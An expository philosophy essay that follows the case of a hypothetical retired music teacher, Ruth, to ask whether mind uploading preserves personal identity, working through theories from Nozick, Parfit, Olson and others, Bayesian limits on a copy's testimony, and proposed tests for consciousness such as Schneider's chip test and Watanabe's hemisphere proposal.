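Under Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a later person is Ruth if she continues Ruth more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. After a harmless scan, the woman at home is Ruth because she has both Ruth's psychology and her brain. After a destructive scan, the copy is Ruth because it has no competitor. If A and B continue Ruth equally closely, neither is Ruth.

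Under Nozick's theory, whether copy A is Ruth can still depend on another copy, B. Suppose A has 90% of Ruth's distinctive memories and starts running on Monday. On Friday the engineers start B, which has 95% of them. If B is now the closest continuer, either A stopped being Ruth on Friday or A never was Ruth, and nothing that happened inside A explains why.

Walker answers that "the same person" is ambiguous. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, philosophers call the twenty printed words tokens and the single English word they share a type. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but people can still read the play because other tokens of it exist. In Walker's view, A and B are two tokens of one type, the Ruth type. A destructive scan ends the original token, which is a real loss, but the type survives in each copy.

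Walker's view needs an account of how much a type can vary. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, holds that two identical tokens stop belonging to the same type as soon as their states diverge. If types are that precise, A and B stop sharing one almost immediately, and the living Ruth changed type every time she had a new thought. A looser type could last a lifetime, but then someone has to say how different a copy can be and still belong to it.

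Wiley and Koene prefer a view called branching identity, which Michael Cerullo has also defended. They hold that a mind can split into several descendants with equal claims to continue it, so A and B both continue Ruth. Wiley compares this to a cell dividing into two cells, neither of which is the original or the copy. He treats personal identity as a relation that points only backwards in time. A and B can each truthfully say "I was Ruth", but it doesn't follow that A is B.

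Branching identity avoids the contradiction by giving up numerical identity, which two different people can't both have with Ruth. Wiley accepts this and says the trouble came from using one word for two relations. He also thinks it makes no sense for Ruth to ask which person she will become. That is hard to accept on the evening before the scan, when she has to decide whether to sign the consent form. The best answer she can get from branching identity is that, if she signs, A and B will both remember doing so.

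### The human organism

Olson doesn't think duplication is the real problem, because the same puzzle arises for science-fiction teleporters that have nothing to do with computers. He thinks uploading fails for a simpler reason:

1. Ruth is a material thing.
2. A material thing can replace all its matter over time, but not all at once.
3. A scan sends information to the computer and none of Ruth's matter.
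4. So the scan can't move Ruth to the computer.

Olson thinks that human beings are most plausibly animals. If they are, a scan can't transfer a person to a computer, because an animal can't be sent as information, however detailed. A person was once an embryo of a few dozen cells, which isn't true of any computer. Many people think that a person would go wherever surgeons moved her brain, which suggests that she is her brain and not the whole animal. That view doesn't support the claim that the copy is the original person either, because a scan doesn't move the brain.

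Walker replies with a story in which scientists discover that an ancient alien machine has been destroying everyone's body each night and replacing it with an exact duplicate, to protect us from radiation. If survival required the same body, everybody would be less than a day old. Walker expects that people would go on using their driving licences and looking after their children, and wouldn't conclude that they were born that morning. He is probably right about how people would behave, but this may only show that they care about something other than the survival of a particular body. Somebody who agreed with Olson might keep using the licence too, since everyone else would be in the same position.

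Olson also asks what would distinguish bringing a person back from making a replica. Suppose the British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica of the philosopher to question, so as to spare the man himself the ordeal. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein himself, to attract tourists. Both would have to run the same brain scan in exactly the same way. If running the scan is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British society can't get a replica.

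Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, explains when this difference disappears. A novelist who wants her book to survive doesn't mind which printed copy survives, but a painter would mind if a gallery burned the canvas and kept a perfect reproduction. Goldwater concludes that engineers could upload Ruth only if she were like the novel, an abstract thing that can exist in many places at once. If she is like the painting, they can send only information about her, as a fax machine sends what is on a sheet of paper but not the paper.

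Olson thinks it absurd that Ruth could be abstract, because she thinks and falls asleep, and abstract patterns don't do anything. Goldwater replies that some abstract things can perhaps change, since an author can revise a novel itself and not just a printed copy. But if A takes up chess and B gives up music, their lives amount to two conflicting revisions of Ruth, and there is no author to choose between them. Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if people are abstract, but doesn't claim that they are.

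The table shows what each theory implies for a faithful copy.

| Theory | One copy, brain destroyed | Two copies, brain destroyed | One copy, Ruth unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | The copy is Ruth | Neither is Ruth | Neither is Ruth |
| Nozick's closest continuer | The copy is Ruth | Neither is Ruth, if they tie | The woman at home is Ruth |
| Walker's types and tokens | Same type, new token | Same type, two new tokens | Only the woman at home is the same token |
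| Branching identity | The copy continues Ruth | Both continue Ruth | Both continue Ruth |
| Olson's material continuity | The copy isn't Ruth | Neither is Ruth | The woman at home is Ruth |

### Gradual replacement against scanning

Gradual replacement frightens many people less than a destructive scan does. Wiley and Koene argue that if both procedures end in the same artificial brain, Ruth's survival can't depend on which one she undergoes. They connect the two procedures through a variant in which devices replace all her neurons at once.

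Instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in where the new brain is. Both move Ruth's mental activity, since even when a device takes over from a neuron beside it, the work moves between about 10 and 100 micrometres. Wiley and Koene see no reason why Ruth should survive a move of a few micrometres but not one across the room. They add that the tiny moves total hundreds or thousands of kilometres over the whole brain. That total proves little, because it sums the moves of many separate neurons, and each neuron's work still moves only a tiny distance.

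Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed. Replacing a whole brain in 100 days would require replacing about 10,000 neurons a second, and replacing it in one day would require about a million a second. Wiley and Koene argue that there is no speed at which Ruth would stop surviving. They also reject the idea that her survival fades gradually as replacement gets faster, because two physically identical brains would then contain different proportions of Ruth and somebody else. They conclude that she survives either both gradual replacement and scanning or neither, and they think she survives both.

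Their argument works well against someone who prefers gradual replacement only because it feels safer. It is weaker against Olson's view that it matters how an object came to exist. A painting and an atom-for-atom forgery are also physically identical, but the painter made only one of them. If Ruth replaces one part of her bicycle each month, she keeps the same bicycle, but if she replaces every part in one afternoon, she has a new one. These cases differ even though there may be no exact speed of replacement that separates them.

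Wiley and Koene anticipate a comparison with heaps of sand, which have no exact minimum size either. They answer that everybody agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas people disagree about whether gradual replacement differs from scanning at all. That is true, but Olson's requirement of material continuity is a reason to think they do differ. In gradual replacement, each device joins a brain that still contains most of what was there a moment before, whereas in a scan none of the old brain goes into the new one.

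According to Goldwater, Chalmers uses a similar argument to conclude that a person would survive instant uploading. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain with silicon each month, and it seems natural to say that he is still there after 100 months. Chalmers sees no reason why the result should differ if the surgeons took hours, minutes or only an instant. Goldwater objects that replacing an object's parts isn't uploading it, just as replacing a sheet of paper scrap by scrap, at any speed, isn't faxing it. The man with the silicon brain is a cyborg who hasn't been transferred anywhere.

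Gradual replacement could also produce two Ruths. It seems to avoid duplication because there is only ever one working brain, but Wiley and Koene point out that the devices could copy what the neurons do and leave them unharmed. The possibility of a duplicate is therefore no reason to prefer gradual replacement. The best reason to prefer it is that Ruth may be a material thing, and even that may not be enough. If she is an animal, she survives only if the animal stays alive. Her body might live on with an artificial brain, as it could with an artificial hip, but the animal would not go with the devices if they later moved to a computer without her body.

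### What matters in survival

Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about which of these theories is right. *What Matters in Survival* distinguishes two claims in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984): that there may be no fact about whether a later person is identical to an earlier one, and that identity isn't what matters in survival anyway. Parfit thought what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called Relation R.

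*Parfit on Identity and Continuity* uses memory to explain the difference between connectedness and continuity. Ruth at 71 is connected to Ruth at 50 if she remembers being 50. She may remember nothing from the age of five, but she is still continuous with the child if at 50 she remembered being 20 and at 20 she remembered being five. Connectedness can be strong or weak, but continuity has no degrees because it depends only on whether the chain of memories reaches back to the child.

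Parfit argued from cases in which a person divides. Suppose that a single copy, A, would give Ruth everything she wants from survival, and that the engineers then make a second copy, B. Making B doesn't change A's memories, plans or character. On Parfit's view, neither copy is now identical to Ruth, so if numerical identity were what mattered, making B would turn a good outcome into one as bad as death. Parfit thought it more reasonable to conclude that each copy still gives Ruth what matters.

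The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep the link with identity by saying that there were two people all along. Olson compares them to two railway lines that share a track for a while and then separate. On Lewis's view, if engineers are going to make A and B, two people are already sitting in Ruth's chair, and they share every thought until the scan, when one becomes A and the other B.

Parfit replied that this doesn't restore the link between identity and what matters in survival. B has all of Ruth's memories and plans, so B stands in the relation that matters to whoever was in the chair before the scan. That includes the person who becomes A, since A and B share a single mental life until the scan. But B's life after the scan is not part of A's. So what matters in survival can hold between two different people even if Lewis counts people correctly.

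A common objection is that bare continuity gives Ruth no reason to care about the copy. Richard Swinburne claimed that such continuity has no value in itself, so if survival were nothing more, we ought not to mind whether we lived or died. Parfit (1982) called claims of this kind too strong. Ruth may well care whether anyone finishes the song cycle she started, and a copy continuous with her would want to finish it and would remember why.

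Olson tests Parfit's view with a hypothetical choice. Kidnappers will scan Ruth harmlessly, make a copy of her, and torture one of the two, and she must choose beforehand which one. If copying preserves everything that matters, a selfish Ruth should be indifferent. Olson is sure that he would choose to have the copy tortured, and suspects that if he were completely selfish he wouldn't care about the copy at all. Most people would probably react the same way. But we have never had to separate our psychology from our bodies, so the reaction could be a habit that is unreliable in this case. Olson says he isn't very confident about it.

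### Copies with 99, 70 and 30 per cent

These arguments mostly assume a perfect copy. Suppose instead that researchers could list 1,000 memories and traits that set Ruth apart from other retired music teachers. One copy has 990 of them, another 700 and a third 300. All three can talk, read music and make tea, because those abilities aren't among the things that set Ruth apart.

Parfit described two series of changes like the thousand small edits that could turn Ruth's copy into her sister. In his psychological spectrum, a surgeon replaces a person's memories and traits with someone else's, a few at a time, while the body stays the same. In the combined spectrum, the surgeon also replaces the body's cells. Wiley and Koene list three ways to describe the middle of such a series: identity could change suddenly at some point, it could blend smoothly from one person into another, or the question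 of who is there could be empty.

If identity changes suddenly, there is a threshold. Parfit's definition of strong connectedness sets one at half the direct connections that normally hold from one day to the next. By roughly that standard, the 99% and 70% copies would pass and the 30% copy would fail. A defender of branching identity could also choose half, because people can survive the removal of one side of the brain. But it is hard to believe that Ruth survives as a copy with 500 of her memories and traits and dies if the engineers lose one more, such as the name of a childhood cat. A threshold at half may be useful to a court or an insurance company, but nobody has discovered that survival depends on it.

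The threshold also makes continuity depend, oddly, on how a copy was made. If each copy in a series keeps a random 99% of the previous copy's distinctive memories and traits, the 36th will have about 70% of Ruth's and the 120th about 30%. Each step is far above the threshold, so the 120th copy is continuous with Ruth. A copy made directly from the scan with the same memories and traits as the 120th would not be, even though it keeps exactly as much of her. If Ruth cares about what is kept, continuity through a long chain should matter little to her without connectedness.

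It therefore seems more reasonable that what matters in survival declines gradually as a copy becomes less complete. The 99% copy would give Ruth nearly all of it. The 70% copy would give her most of it, and would probably feel to her family like Ruth after a serious illness. Any two 70% copies would share at least 40% of her, but two 30% copies might share nothing distinctive, if one had only her childhood and the other only her marriage. It would be odd to call each of them Ruth, but each would preserve something of her.

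Ruth's concern needn't fall in proportion to the percentage, since she values some memories and traits more than others. What fills the gaps also matters. A copy with 300 of Ruth's memories and traits and 700 blanks is a damaged remnant of Ruth. If the engineers filled the blanks from a scan of her sister, the result would be more like the sister than like Ruth.

People may hesitate to apply this to the living. If dementia left Ruth with 30% of her distinctive memories and traits, her husband would still say that he was visiting his wife, perhaps partly because he still sees and touches the same living woman. The 30% copy has no such link to her, so he could consistently call his sick wife Ruth and refuse to call the copy Ruth. On Olson's view, the percentages have no bearing on identity. The 99% copy is no more Ruth than the 30% copy, because both were made by transferring information.

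Parfit concluded that the question of whether the copy is the same person is empty in the middle of the combined spectrum. If we knew how many of Ruth's memories and traits a copy had, say 500 of 1,000, how the engineers made it and what it runs on, there would be nothing further to find out. Saying "it's Ruth" or "it isn't" would be a choice about how to use her name.

Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023), a set of teaching notes, explains why it is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether a copy is the same person. Suppose a copy of Ruth will wake up in a white room. If there is no fact about whether the copy is Ruth, there is no fact about whether Ruth will see the room. But it seems that she must either see it or not. In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb also thinks there is a definite answer to whether a copy's experiences will be his, although he can't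 say what would make them his. He thinks the copy could share all his memories and still not be him.

Parfit's defenders can reply that the copy definitely sees the white room, and that the only indefinite matter is whether the name "Ruth" applies to it. This reply succeeds if a person is nothing more than a body, a brain and connected mental states. If there is something more, such as a soul or the bare self that Gäb describes, then even the 50% copy could either definitely be Ruth or definitely not be her. Whether anyone could detect which is a separate question.

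### Two meanings of "only a copy"

Walker describes a choice between two versions of a lost Shakespeare play. One is in Shakespeare's own handwriting but lacks the last two pages, and the other is a complete copy by an assistant. Anybody who cares mainly about the play should choose the complete copy.

Walker then applies this to people. In his thought experiment, you will have a massive stroke within twelve hours that will damage your memory and intelligence. Aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies can survive. Walker tells people to choose selfishly, so that concern for their families can't explain their answers. Most of those he asked would choose the replica, which he takes to mean that they expect to survive as the replica. His informal survey is weak evidence for that conclusion, because people may not be able to ignore their families even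 when asked to.

The example is more useful for separating two complaints. The stroke patient would be the same person with a damaged mind, while the replica would have an undamaged mind but might be a different person. So "it isn't her" and "it's worse than she was" can each be true without the other. "Only a copy" can mean either that Ruth is gone or that the copy is flawed, like a photocopy with parts missing or blurred.

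Two questions help to show whether someone is complaining about the copy's quality or its identity. Would the complaint disappear if the copy were perfect, and would it disappear if Ruth were alive? When Ruth's daughter says that the copy is only a copy because it has forgotten their holiday, her complaint is about quality. A perfect copy would satisfy her, but finding her mother alive wouldn't improve the copy's memory. When Ruth's husband says that the copy is charming and remembers everything but his wife is dead, his complaint is about identity. More accurate scanning wouldn't help, and he would withdraw the complaint only if Ruth were alive.

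On the evening before the scan, Ruth might fear both that she won't wake up and that she will wake up without her music. If Parfit is right, these fears overlap, because a copy that lacks most of what was distinctive about her also preserves less of what matters in survival. At 30%, her husband and daughter might both be objecting to the same missing memories.

Having little overlap with the original doesn't make the copy a worse person. Suppose the engineers fill the gaps in the 30% copy by giving it exceptional patience and a concert pianist's technique. It would be kinder than Ruth and play better than she ever did, but very little of her would be left. Her husband could enjoy its playing and still refuse to call it his wife.

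## Whether subjective continuity can be verified from outside

When Ruth's husband first talks to the copy, he asks whether she is in there, and it answers at once that of course she is. He wants to know whether the copy feels anything (the experience question) and whether its experience continues Ruth's, as hers continued from one day to the next, or is the beginning of someone else's (the continuity question). Subjective continuity is the supposed fact that Ruth's own experience continues in the copy.

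A copy that feels nothing can't continue Ruth's experience. A conscious copy may or may not continue it, but in either case it would wake up remembering Ruth's life and believing that it was her.

### What the copy's word is worth

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

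The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose Ruth's husband is 30% confident that her experience will continue in the copy. Ruth was looking forward to the upload, so a faithful copy has, say, a 98% chance of waking up and saying "I am still me". That chance depends on how her brain worked and how well the engineers copied it, so it is 98% whether her experience continued or stopped. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he should remain 30% confident after hearing the copy say it.

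A memory test is different because the copy's answers depend on whether it has the memory. Suppose the husband is also 30% confident that the copy has kept Ruth's memory of getting lost in Vienna, and a tester asks which of ten friends was with her. A copy with the memory would be right 80% of the time, allowing for lapses, while a copy without it would have to guess.

| Evidence | Claim | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
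|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am still me" | Ruth's experience goes on in the copy | 98% | 98% | 1 | 30% |
| Right answer about Vienna | The copy has the memory | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| Wrong answer about Vienna | The copy has the memory | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 9% |

More testimony wouldn't help. If faithful copies of a thousand people all said they had survived, each report would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the combined ratio would also be 1. Gäb expects that an upload of him would say it was him whether or not it was.

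The ratio is exactly 1 only if continuity makes no difference to what the copy says. Somebody who thinks souls control brains could say it does make a difference. If Ruth's soul chose her words and didn't follow her into the computer, the copy should talk differently from her, or not at all. In that case, ordinary tests of fidelity would detect the difference.

The husband may also not know whether the copy is faithful. If he doesn't, a fluent "I am still me" is weak evidence that the copying worked, and it should slightly encourage anyone who thinks survival depends on good copying. He would learn much more from the question about Vienna.

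If the copy instead says "I'm not Ruth, she's dead", this could just be a fault, though her husband may take it as a confession. Some psychiatric patients sincerely insist that they are dead, and nobody believes them. Suppose an accurate copy of Ruth would deny being her 2% of the time, and a copy with a damaged sense of self would do so 40% of the time. A denial would then be 20 times as likely from a damaged copy, which would raise the probability of damage from 5% to 51%. This is relevant to continuity only if that kind of damage is. And if Ruth had been sceptical about uploading, even an accurate copy would say that it wasn't her.

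### Whether the copy could know

If the copy is conscious, it can know that it is having experiences now, while its questioners have to take its word for it. But whether Ruth's experience continued in the copy is also a question about the past, and for that the copy has to rely on memory. It would remember signing the consent form and lying down in the scanner whether or not her experience had continued.

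The copy could reason, "I'm here, so I survived," but this would not show that Ruth had survived. The copy would be right that it was here, but "I" refers to whoever is speaking, and the copy would be speaking even if Ruth's experience had ended.

Gäb says that, from his own point of view, persisting through an upload would be like falling asleep and waking up, while failing to persist would be like dying. He adds that if he doesn't persist, he won't be able to notice. So nobody can ever report that an upload failed in this way. If Ruth's experience ended at the scan, she isn't there to find out, and her copy sincerely reports that the upload succeeded.

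Scanning Ruth while she was awake wouldn't help verify continuity. A copy started at the exact moment of the scan would remember no gap in its experience, but a scan can copy that memory too. Wiley argues that in a harmless scan of this sort the stream of consciousness branches, whereas many people assume that it stays in the original brain and a new one begins in the upload. On either view, Ruth and the copy would both remember an unbroken afternoon.

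Gäb also imagines linking two people's brains so that one person's thoughts replace the other's. Both see the same flower and feel the same way about it, yet he thinks each has a separate experience, with its own quality of being "mine". If he is right, the copy can't tell whether it continues the original person by examining its experiences, because they would all seem to be its own even if it were a new person.

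### Waking from sleep or anaesthesia

Ruth's memories were no better evidence of continuity on an ordinary morning. She woke, remembered the evening before, and assumed she was the woman who had gone to bed. A duplicate that had replaced her overnight, as in Walker's story, would have assumed the same. General anaesthesia is a closer parallel to the scan than sleep is, because sleepers often dream, while patients usually remember nothing between the injection and the recovery room.

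Someone who favours uploading could use this parallel to argue that it seems unfair to ask the copy to prove its identity, since nobody asks a patient to prove that she is the person who went into the operating theatre. A sceptic could instead argue that if the copy's memories prove nothing, neither do the patient's, so any of us might be only a few hours old.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves high confidence as high as it was, so Bayes' rule doesn't force the sceptic's conclusion. Before an operation, Ruth's husband would have been nearly certain that if she woke up at all, she would wake up as herself, because he knew the same living brain would be there throughout. He didn't need her to confirm it afterwards. He has no such reason to be confident about the copy. So someone who thinks that survival depends on the brain can consistently trust anaesthesia and distrust uploading.

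The parallel between the patient and a faithful copy removes the doubt for someone who thinks survival consists of memory and character, because both have what survival requires on that view.

If the self is separate from both the brain and its memories, as Gäb suspects, the same doubt applies to ordinary survival. He admits he doesn't know how his self persists from one day to the next, but says he knows it does because he keeps experiencing his experiences as his own. The copy could give the same reason, and he doesn't accept it from the copy. By his own standard, he has no better evidence that he survived last night than that he would survive an upload.

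### Schneider's chip test

A test could instead rely on what a living person notices while her brain is still mostly biological. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2016) proposes one such procedure, the chip test. With Ruth as the patient, it would work as follows:

1. While Ruth is awake, surgeons suppress a small part of her brain that contributes to experience, such as part of her visual cortex.
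2. A microchip takes over, receiving the signals that this part would have received and sending out its own.
3. Ruth checks whether anything is missing from her experience, such as a patch of what she sees.
4. If something is missing, the surgeons stop. Otherwise, they replace the next part.
5. Ruth passes if they replace her whole brain without her noticing any loss.

The test addresses the experience question. A single failure would mean little, because the engineers might have made a bad chip. If the engineers kept failing for years, Schneider thinks people should perhaps conclude that the material can't give rise to consciousness. If they succeeded, the material would be suitable, but a particular machine made from it might still lack the right organisation. She adds that the test has to use the same kind of chip, in the same design, as the machine being assessed. Ruth's copy runs on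 an ordinary computer, so a success with brain implants wouldn't automatically apply to it.

The chip test assumes that Ruth would notice a loss. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the people who want such a test shouldn't grant this assumption, an objection they call the audience problem. Anyone who believes an all-chip Ruth when she says she is conscious doesn't need the test, and anyone who doesn't believe her has to explain why she was trustworthy when she still had one or ten neuron-based regions left.

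The problem arises on any view of introspection, the process by which people notice their own experiences. Some philosophers hold that a genuine introspective judgment contains the experience it is about, so it can't be mistaken. On that view, if an all-chip Ruth had no experience, she wouldn't be introspecting at all, and a sceptic would have to ask when she stopped. Others hold that introspection can be mistaken, so she might still be introspecting, but wrongly, and the sceptic would need to know when the errors began. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't solve the problem, because people can miss a gradual change more easily than a sudden one.

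Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose one part of Ruth's brain monitors her experience by querying other regions, and region B is normally responsible for feeling thirsty. The surgeons replace B with a chip that does the same work. When next queried, the chip returns the signal B would have sent, and Ruth concludes she is thirsty. She would conclude this whether or not the chip supported any feeling of thirst, so her report again has a likelihood ratio of 1.

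Schneider considered "sham qualia chips", designed to make people believe that they still had an experience they had lost. She thought that building them would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so people would know about it. But Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that chips could mislead people without anyone intending it, because engineers who honestly try to copy a brain region's signals will also copy the signals that introspection uses.

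Ruth's report can therefore be informative only if a chip changes the signals. Schneider thinks this may happen, since it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will be functional isomorphs. However, *Artificial You*, a review of her later book in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes the chip in the test as functionally isomorphic to the part it replaces. If a chip is imperfect and Ruth notices a hole in her vision, the cause could be the chip's signals rather than its material. An improved chip might then stop her from reporting the hole without restoring the experience.

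Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for replacing the brain gradually. A one-step upload might behave like Ruth but pass signals in only one direction where her brain had loops. Gradual replacement could reveal such differences in organisation, which matter to supporters of integrated information theory.

The continuity question can also complicate a failed chip test. A commenter on Schneider's post pointed out that if Ruth loses part of her visual experience, the chip might still support experience that isn't hers. She would report a gap, and the surgeons would wrongly conclude that the chip supported no experience.

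### Watanabe's joined hemispheres

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, wants to connect a machine to a living brain so that a person can experience directly whether the machine is conscious. According to his faculty page, *WATANABE Masataka*, he thinks this is the only method left because neither outside observation nor objective measurement of a machine's workings could settle the question.

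He got the idea from split-brain patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry's studies of these patients suggested that each hemisphere then has its own stream of consciousness. Each hemisphere also receives the opposite half of the visual field. In OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the abstract of a lecture in Okinawa, Watanabe proposes to replace one hemisphere with a machine. Combined with the details on his faculty page, the test has four steps:

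1. Engineers build an artificial right hemisphere based on a theory of how brains produce visual experience.
2. Surgeons cut the fibres between the subject's hemispheres and insert a sheet with electrodes on both sides, which can read from and write to each fibre separately.
3. They connect the subject's left hemisphere to the artificial right one.
4. The subject reports whether the left and right halves of the scene appear as a unified whole.

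If they do, Watanabe concludes that the machine has visual experience and that it has joined the subject's own. His test addresses the experience question, and it gets closer to the continuity question than the chip test does because, if it worked as he hopes, a living person's experience would extend into a machine.

His conclusion depends on the assumption that the intact brain is a "master-master" system for visual consciousness, in which each hemisphere produces its own share of the experience and neither is subordinate. Split-brain patients give this some support, since their hemispheres seem to be separately conscious. But a hemisphere might still be able to build a picture of the whole scene from the other's signals. If the left hemisphere could do that, the subject could report a whole scene even if the signals came from an unconscious machine. Udell and Schwitzgebel's objection to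 Schneider's test therefore applies here too, because the subject's report depends on what reaches the biological half of the brain.

As a control, the testers could sometimes replace the artificial hemisphere, without telling the subject, with a simple program that turned a camera image into plausible signals. If the subject still saw a whole scene, then seeing one with the artificial hemisphere would be no evidence for the theory built into it. If the subject saw a whole scene only with the artificial hemisphere, that would be better evidence, though the simple program might have failed just because it sent worse signals.

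Ruth's copy couldn't take this test, because the scan destroyed the hemispheres that the engineers would have to connect to it. Another person could take it with a machine of the same kind. A success might convince that person that such machines can have experience, but it wouldn't show that Ruth's experience had continued in her copy.

Watanabe has also turned the test into a method of uploading, which he thinks would preserve continuity where scanning a dead brain would not. According to Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, engineers would first build a "neutral" machine, not shaped by anyone's memories, using wiring from dead brains and training it on large amounts of video. Surgeons would connect each of the patient's hemispheres to an artificial partner. Whenever the patient remembered something, the artificial hemispheres would take part and store the memory. When the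 biological hemispheres died, the artificial ones would carry on, and engineers would connect them to each other. Watanabe argues there would be no moment of death, just as there is none when surgeons cut the corpus callosum. All of this is still theoretical.

*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, objects that the procedure produces several minds, none of them numerically identical to the patient. The artificial hemispheres form one mind once they are connected to each other, and the two separated biological hemispheres are two more. The post compares this to an early embryo splitting into identical twins, where it is unclear whether the original embryo has survived. It suggests asking instead whether what matters to the patient persists.

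The procedure also doesn't produce the missing evidence. While the biological hemispheres are alive, the patient may feel that her experience includes the machine. After they die, the machine will remember that feeling and report no interruption, but it would do so even if the patient's share of the experience had ended with her brain.

### Batteries of tests

Doctors face a similar question when they try to tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. In 2024, Bayne, Seth and colleagues reviewed the tests proposed for such patients, and for infants, animals and machines, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*. They call these C-tests and treat them as a set to be used together, since no single test is decisive. The table below lists four of them, and its last column is inferred from how each test works.

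| Test | What happens | Ruth's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Command following | A patient imagines playing tennis or walking through her home while researchers record her brain activity | A faithful emulation's simulated neurons would show the same patterns |
| Perturbational complexity index | Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the response is | The simulated neurons would respond as Ruth's did, but the computer's circuits might not |
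| Global effect | A patient hears sequences of sounds, and researchers look for a response when one breaks the overall pattern | A faithful emulation would respond as Ruth did |
| AI consciousness test | A machine that has learned almost nothing about consciousness answers questions about ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies | Unusable, because the copy knows everything that Ruth knew about consciousness |

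Bayne and colleagues assess a test partly by its sensitivity, meaning what share of conscious systems pass, and its specificity, meaning what share of unconscious ones fail. They stress that specificity can differ between populations. For example, following commands may be a very reliable sign of consciousness in people but not in some kinds of AI.

Suppose that 60% of conscious but unresponsive patients pass the command test and only 1% of unconscious ones do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 60, which is strong evidence of consciousness. But a faithful emulation of a waking brain would pass, say, 95% of the time whether or not computers can support experience. If the husband doubts that they can, a pass by his wife's copy has a likelihood ratio of 95 / 95, or 1. It gives him no evidence that the copy is conscious, although the same result from his unresponsive wife could convince him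 that she was.

The battery of tests would be more useful if his doubt were about the quality of the copying. An inaccurate copy might be silent, with its simulated neurons in a state like deep anaesthesia. Complexity measurements could distinguish such a copy from one that was awake but unable to speak, provided that computers can support experience.

Testers would also have to decide where to measure the complexity index. They could stimulate the simulated neurons and find a complex response. Supporters of integrated information theory would want to measure the computer's physical circuits instead, where they expect little integration whatever the program does. Choosing between these measurements requires a theory of consciousness, but the test was supposed to work without one.

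Validating the tests is hard for the same reason. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes two strategies from Bayne and colleagues' review: adapting tests that scientists already accept, and basing tests on a theory. Brown, Paul and Birch discuss another, the iterative natural kind strategy, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*. Researchers start with every test that looks at all plausible, see which results cluster together, try to explain the clusters, use the explanation to improve the set of tests, and repeat.

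Bayne and colleagues propose starting with cases close to healthy adult humans. Brown and colleagues reply that it is unclear what counts as close. Unlike a language model, an octopus can't talk, but it has a living brain. Brown and colleagues would include many animals from the start, because researchers can apply a wide range of tests to them. They also ask whether measures such as the complexity index track experience itself or only states such as sleep and coma, which might occur with or without it.

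That worry is especially serious for an emulation. If its results clustered exactly as a human brain's do, this would show that the engineers had reproduced the functions behind the tests. Clustering could still help indirectly by leading scientists to a mechanism that an emulation lacks, such as some process in living cells. That would be a reason to doubt that the copy has experiences.

Later papers disagree about whether such tests need a theory of consciousness. *Consciousness at sea* argues that without one, there is little reason to think a proposed marker of consciousness is reliable. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that relying on a theory is also a problem, because different theories can give conflicting verdicts on the same machine. A verdict is therefore arbitrary unless someone has shown which theory to use.

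*Consciousness*, a paper on integrated information theory, suggests testing a theory first on one's own experience. One could check, for example, whether the theory's measure falls during anaesthesia and rises during dreams, and whether experience changes when a suitable circuit is connected to the brain. A theory that did well could then be applied to other people, to monkeys and eventually to more distant cases. The last step is the weak point because theories that make the same predictions about every human and monkey can still differ about computers.

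None of these tests addresses the continuity question, and even a perfect test for consciousness wouldn't. Such a test would give a positive result for Ruth the day before the scan and for the copy afterwards, but it would also give one for Ruth's sister, who is a different person. Positive results for Ruth and the copy therefore wouldn't show that Ruth's experience continues in the copy.

### Whether there is anything left to test

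Parfit's followers hold that there is no undiscovered fact about whether the original's experience continued in the copy. On their view, "her experience went on" and "a new experience began with all her memories" describe the same events. The copy's testimony therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't favor either description, because the two don't refer to different possibilities.

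People who believe in a further fact think there are two possibilities and that the difference between them matters more than anything else. Gäb says that selves are distinct but not distinguishable, and that he could know whether his own would survive only if he had a theory of how a self arises, which nobody has. On this view, Ruth's experience could have ended at the scan without leaving a trace that anyone, including the copy, could find.

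Michael Cerullo, a defender of branching identity, thinks differences like this have no practical importance. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, he compares rival explanations of why brains produce experience to rival interpretations of quantum mechanics, which engineers can ignore because no measurement distinguishes them. He argues that the best current science suggests an upload would be conscious and, less certainly, that identity would continue too.

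His comparison works for engineers but not for Ruth. If there is a further fact, it determines whether she has any future after the scan. Gäb advises a dying person to accept the offer because she has nothing to lose. But a healthy woman of 40 might have to give up another 40 years of life for a copy that will run for 100. If she cares only about years of her own experience, she should be more than 40% confident of continuity before she agrees. Earlier uploads' reports that they are delighted give her no reason to become more confident, however many there are.

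Adrian Kent suggests in *Replication Ethics* that Parfit may be right given present knowledge, but that science could still discover a relevant further fact. He compares this to fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, if a mother had several partners, people might reasonably have thought that being the father meant only acting as the father and being accepted as one. Genetics revealed a further fact that many people care about. Similarly, a future theory of consciousness might imply that a person can have only one successor, or that a program on a standard computer never continues anybody.

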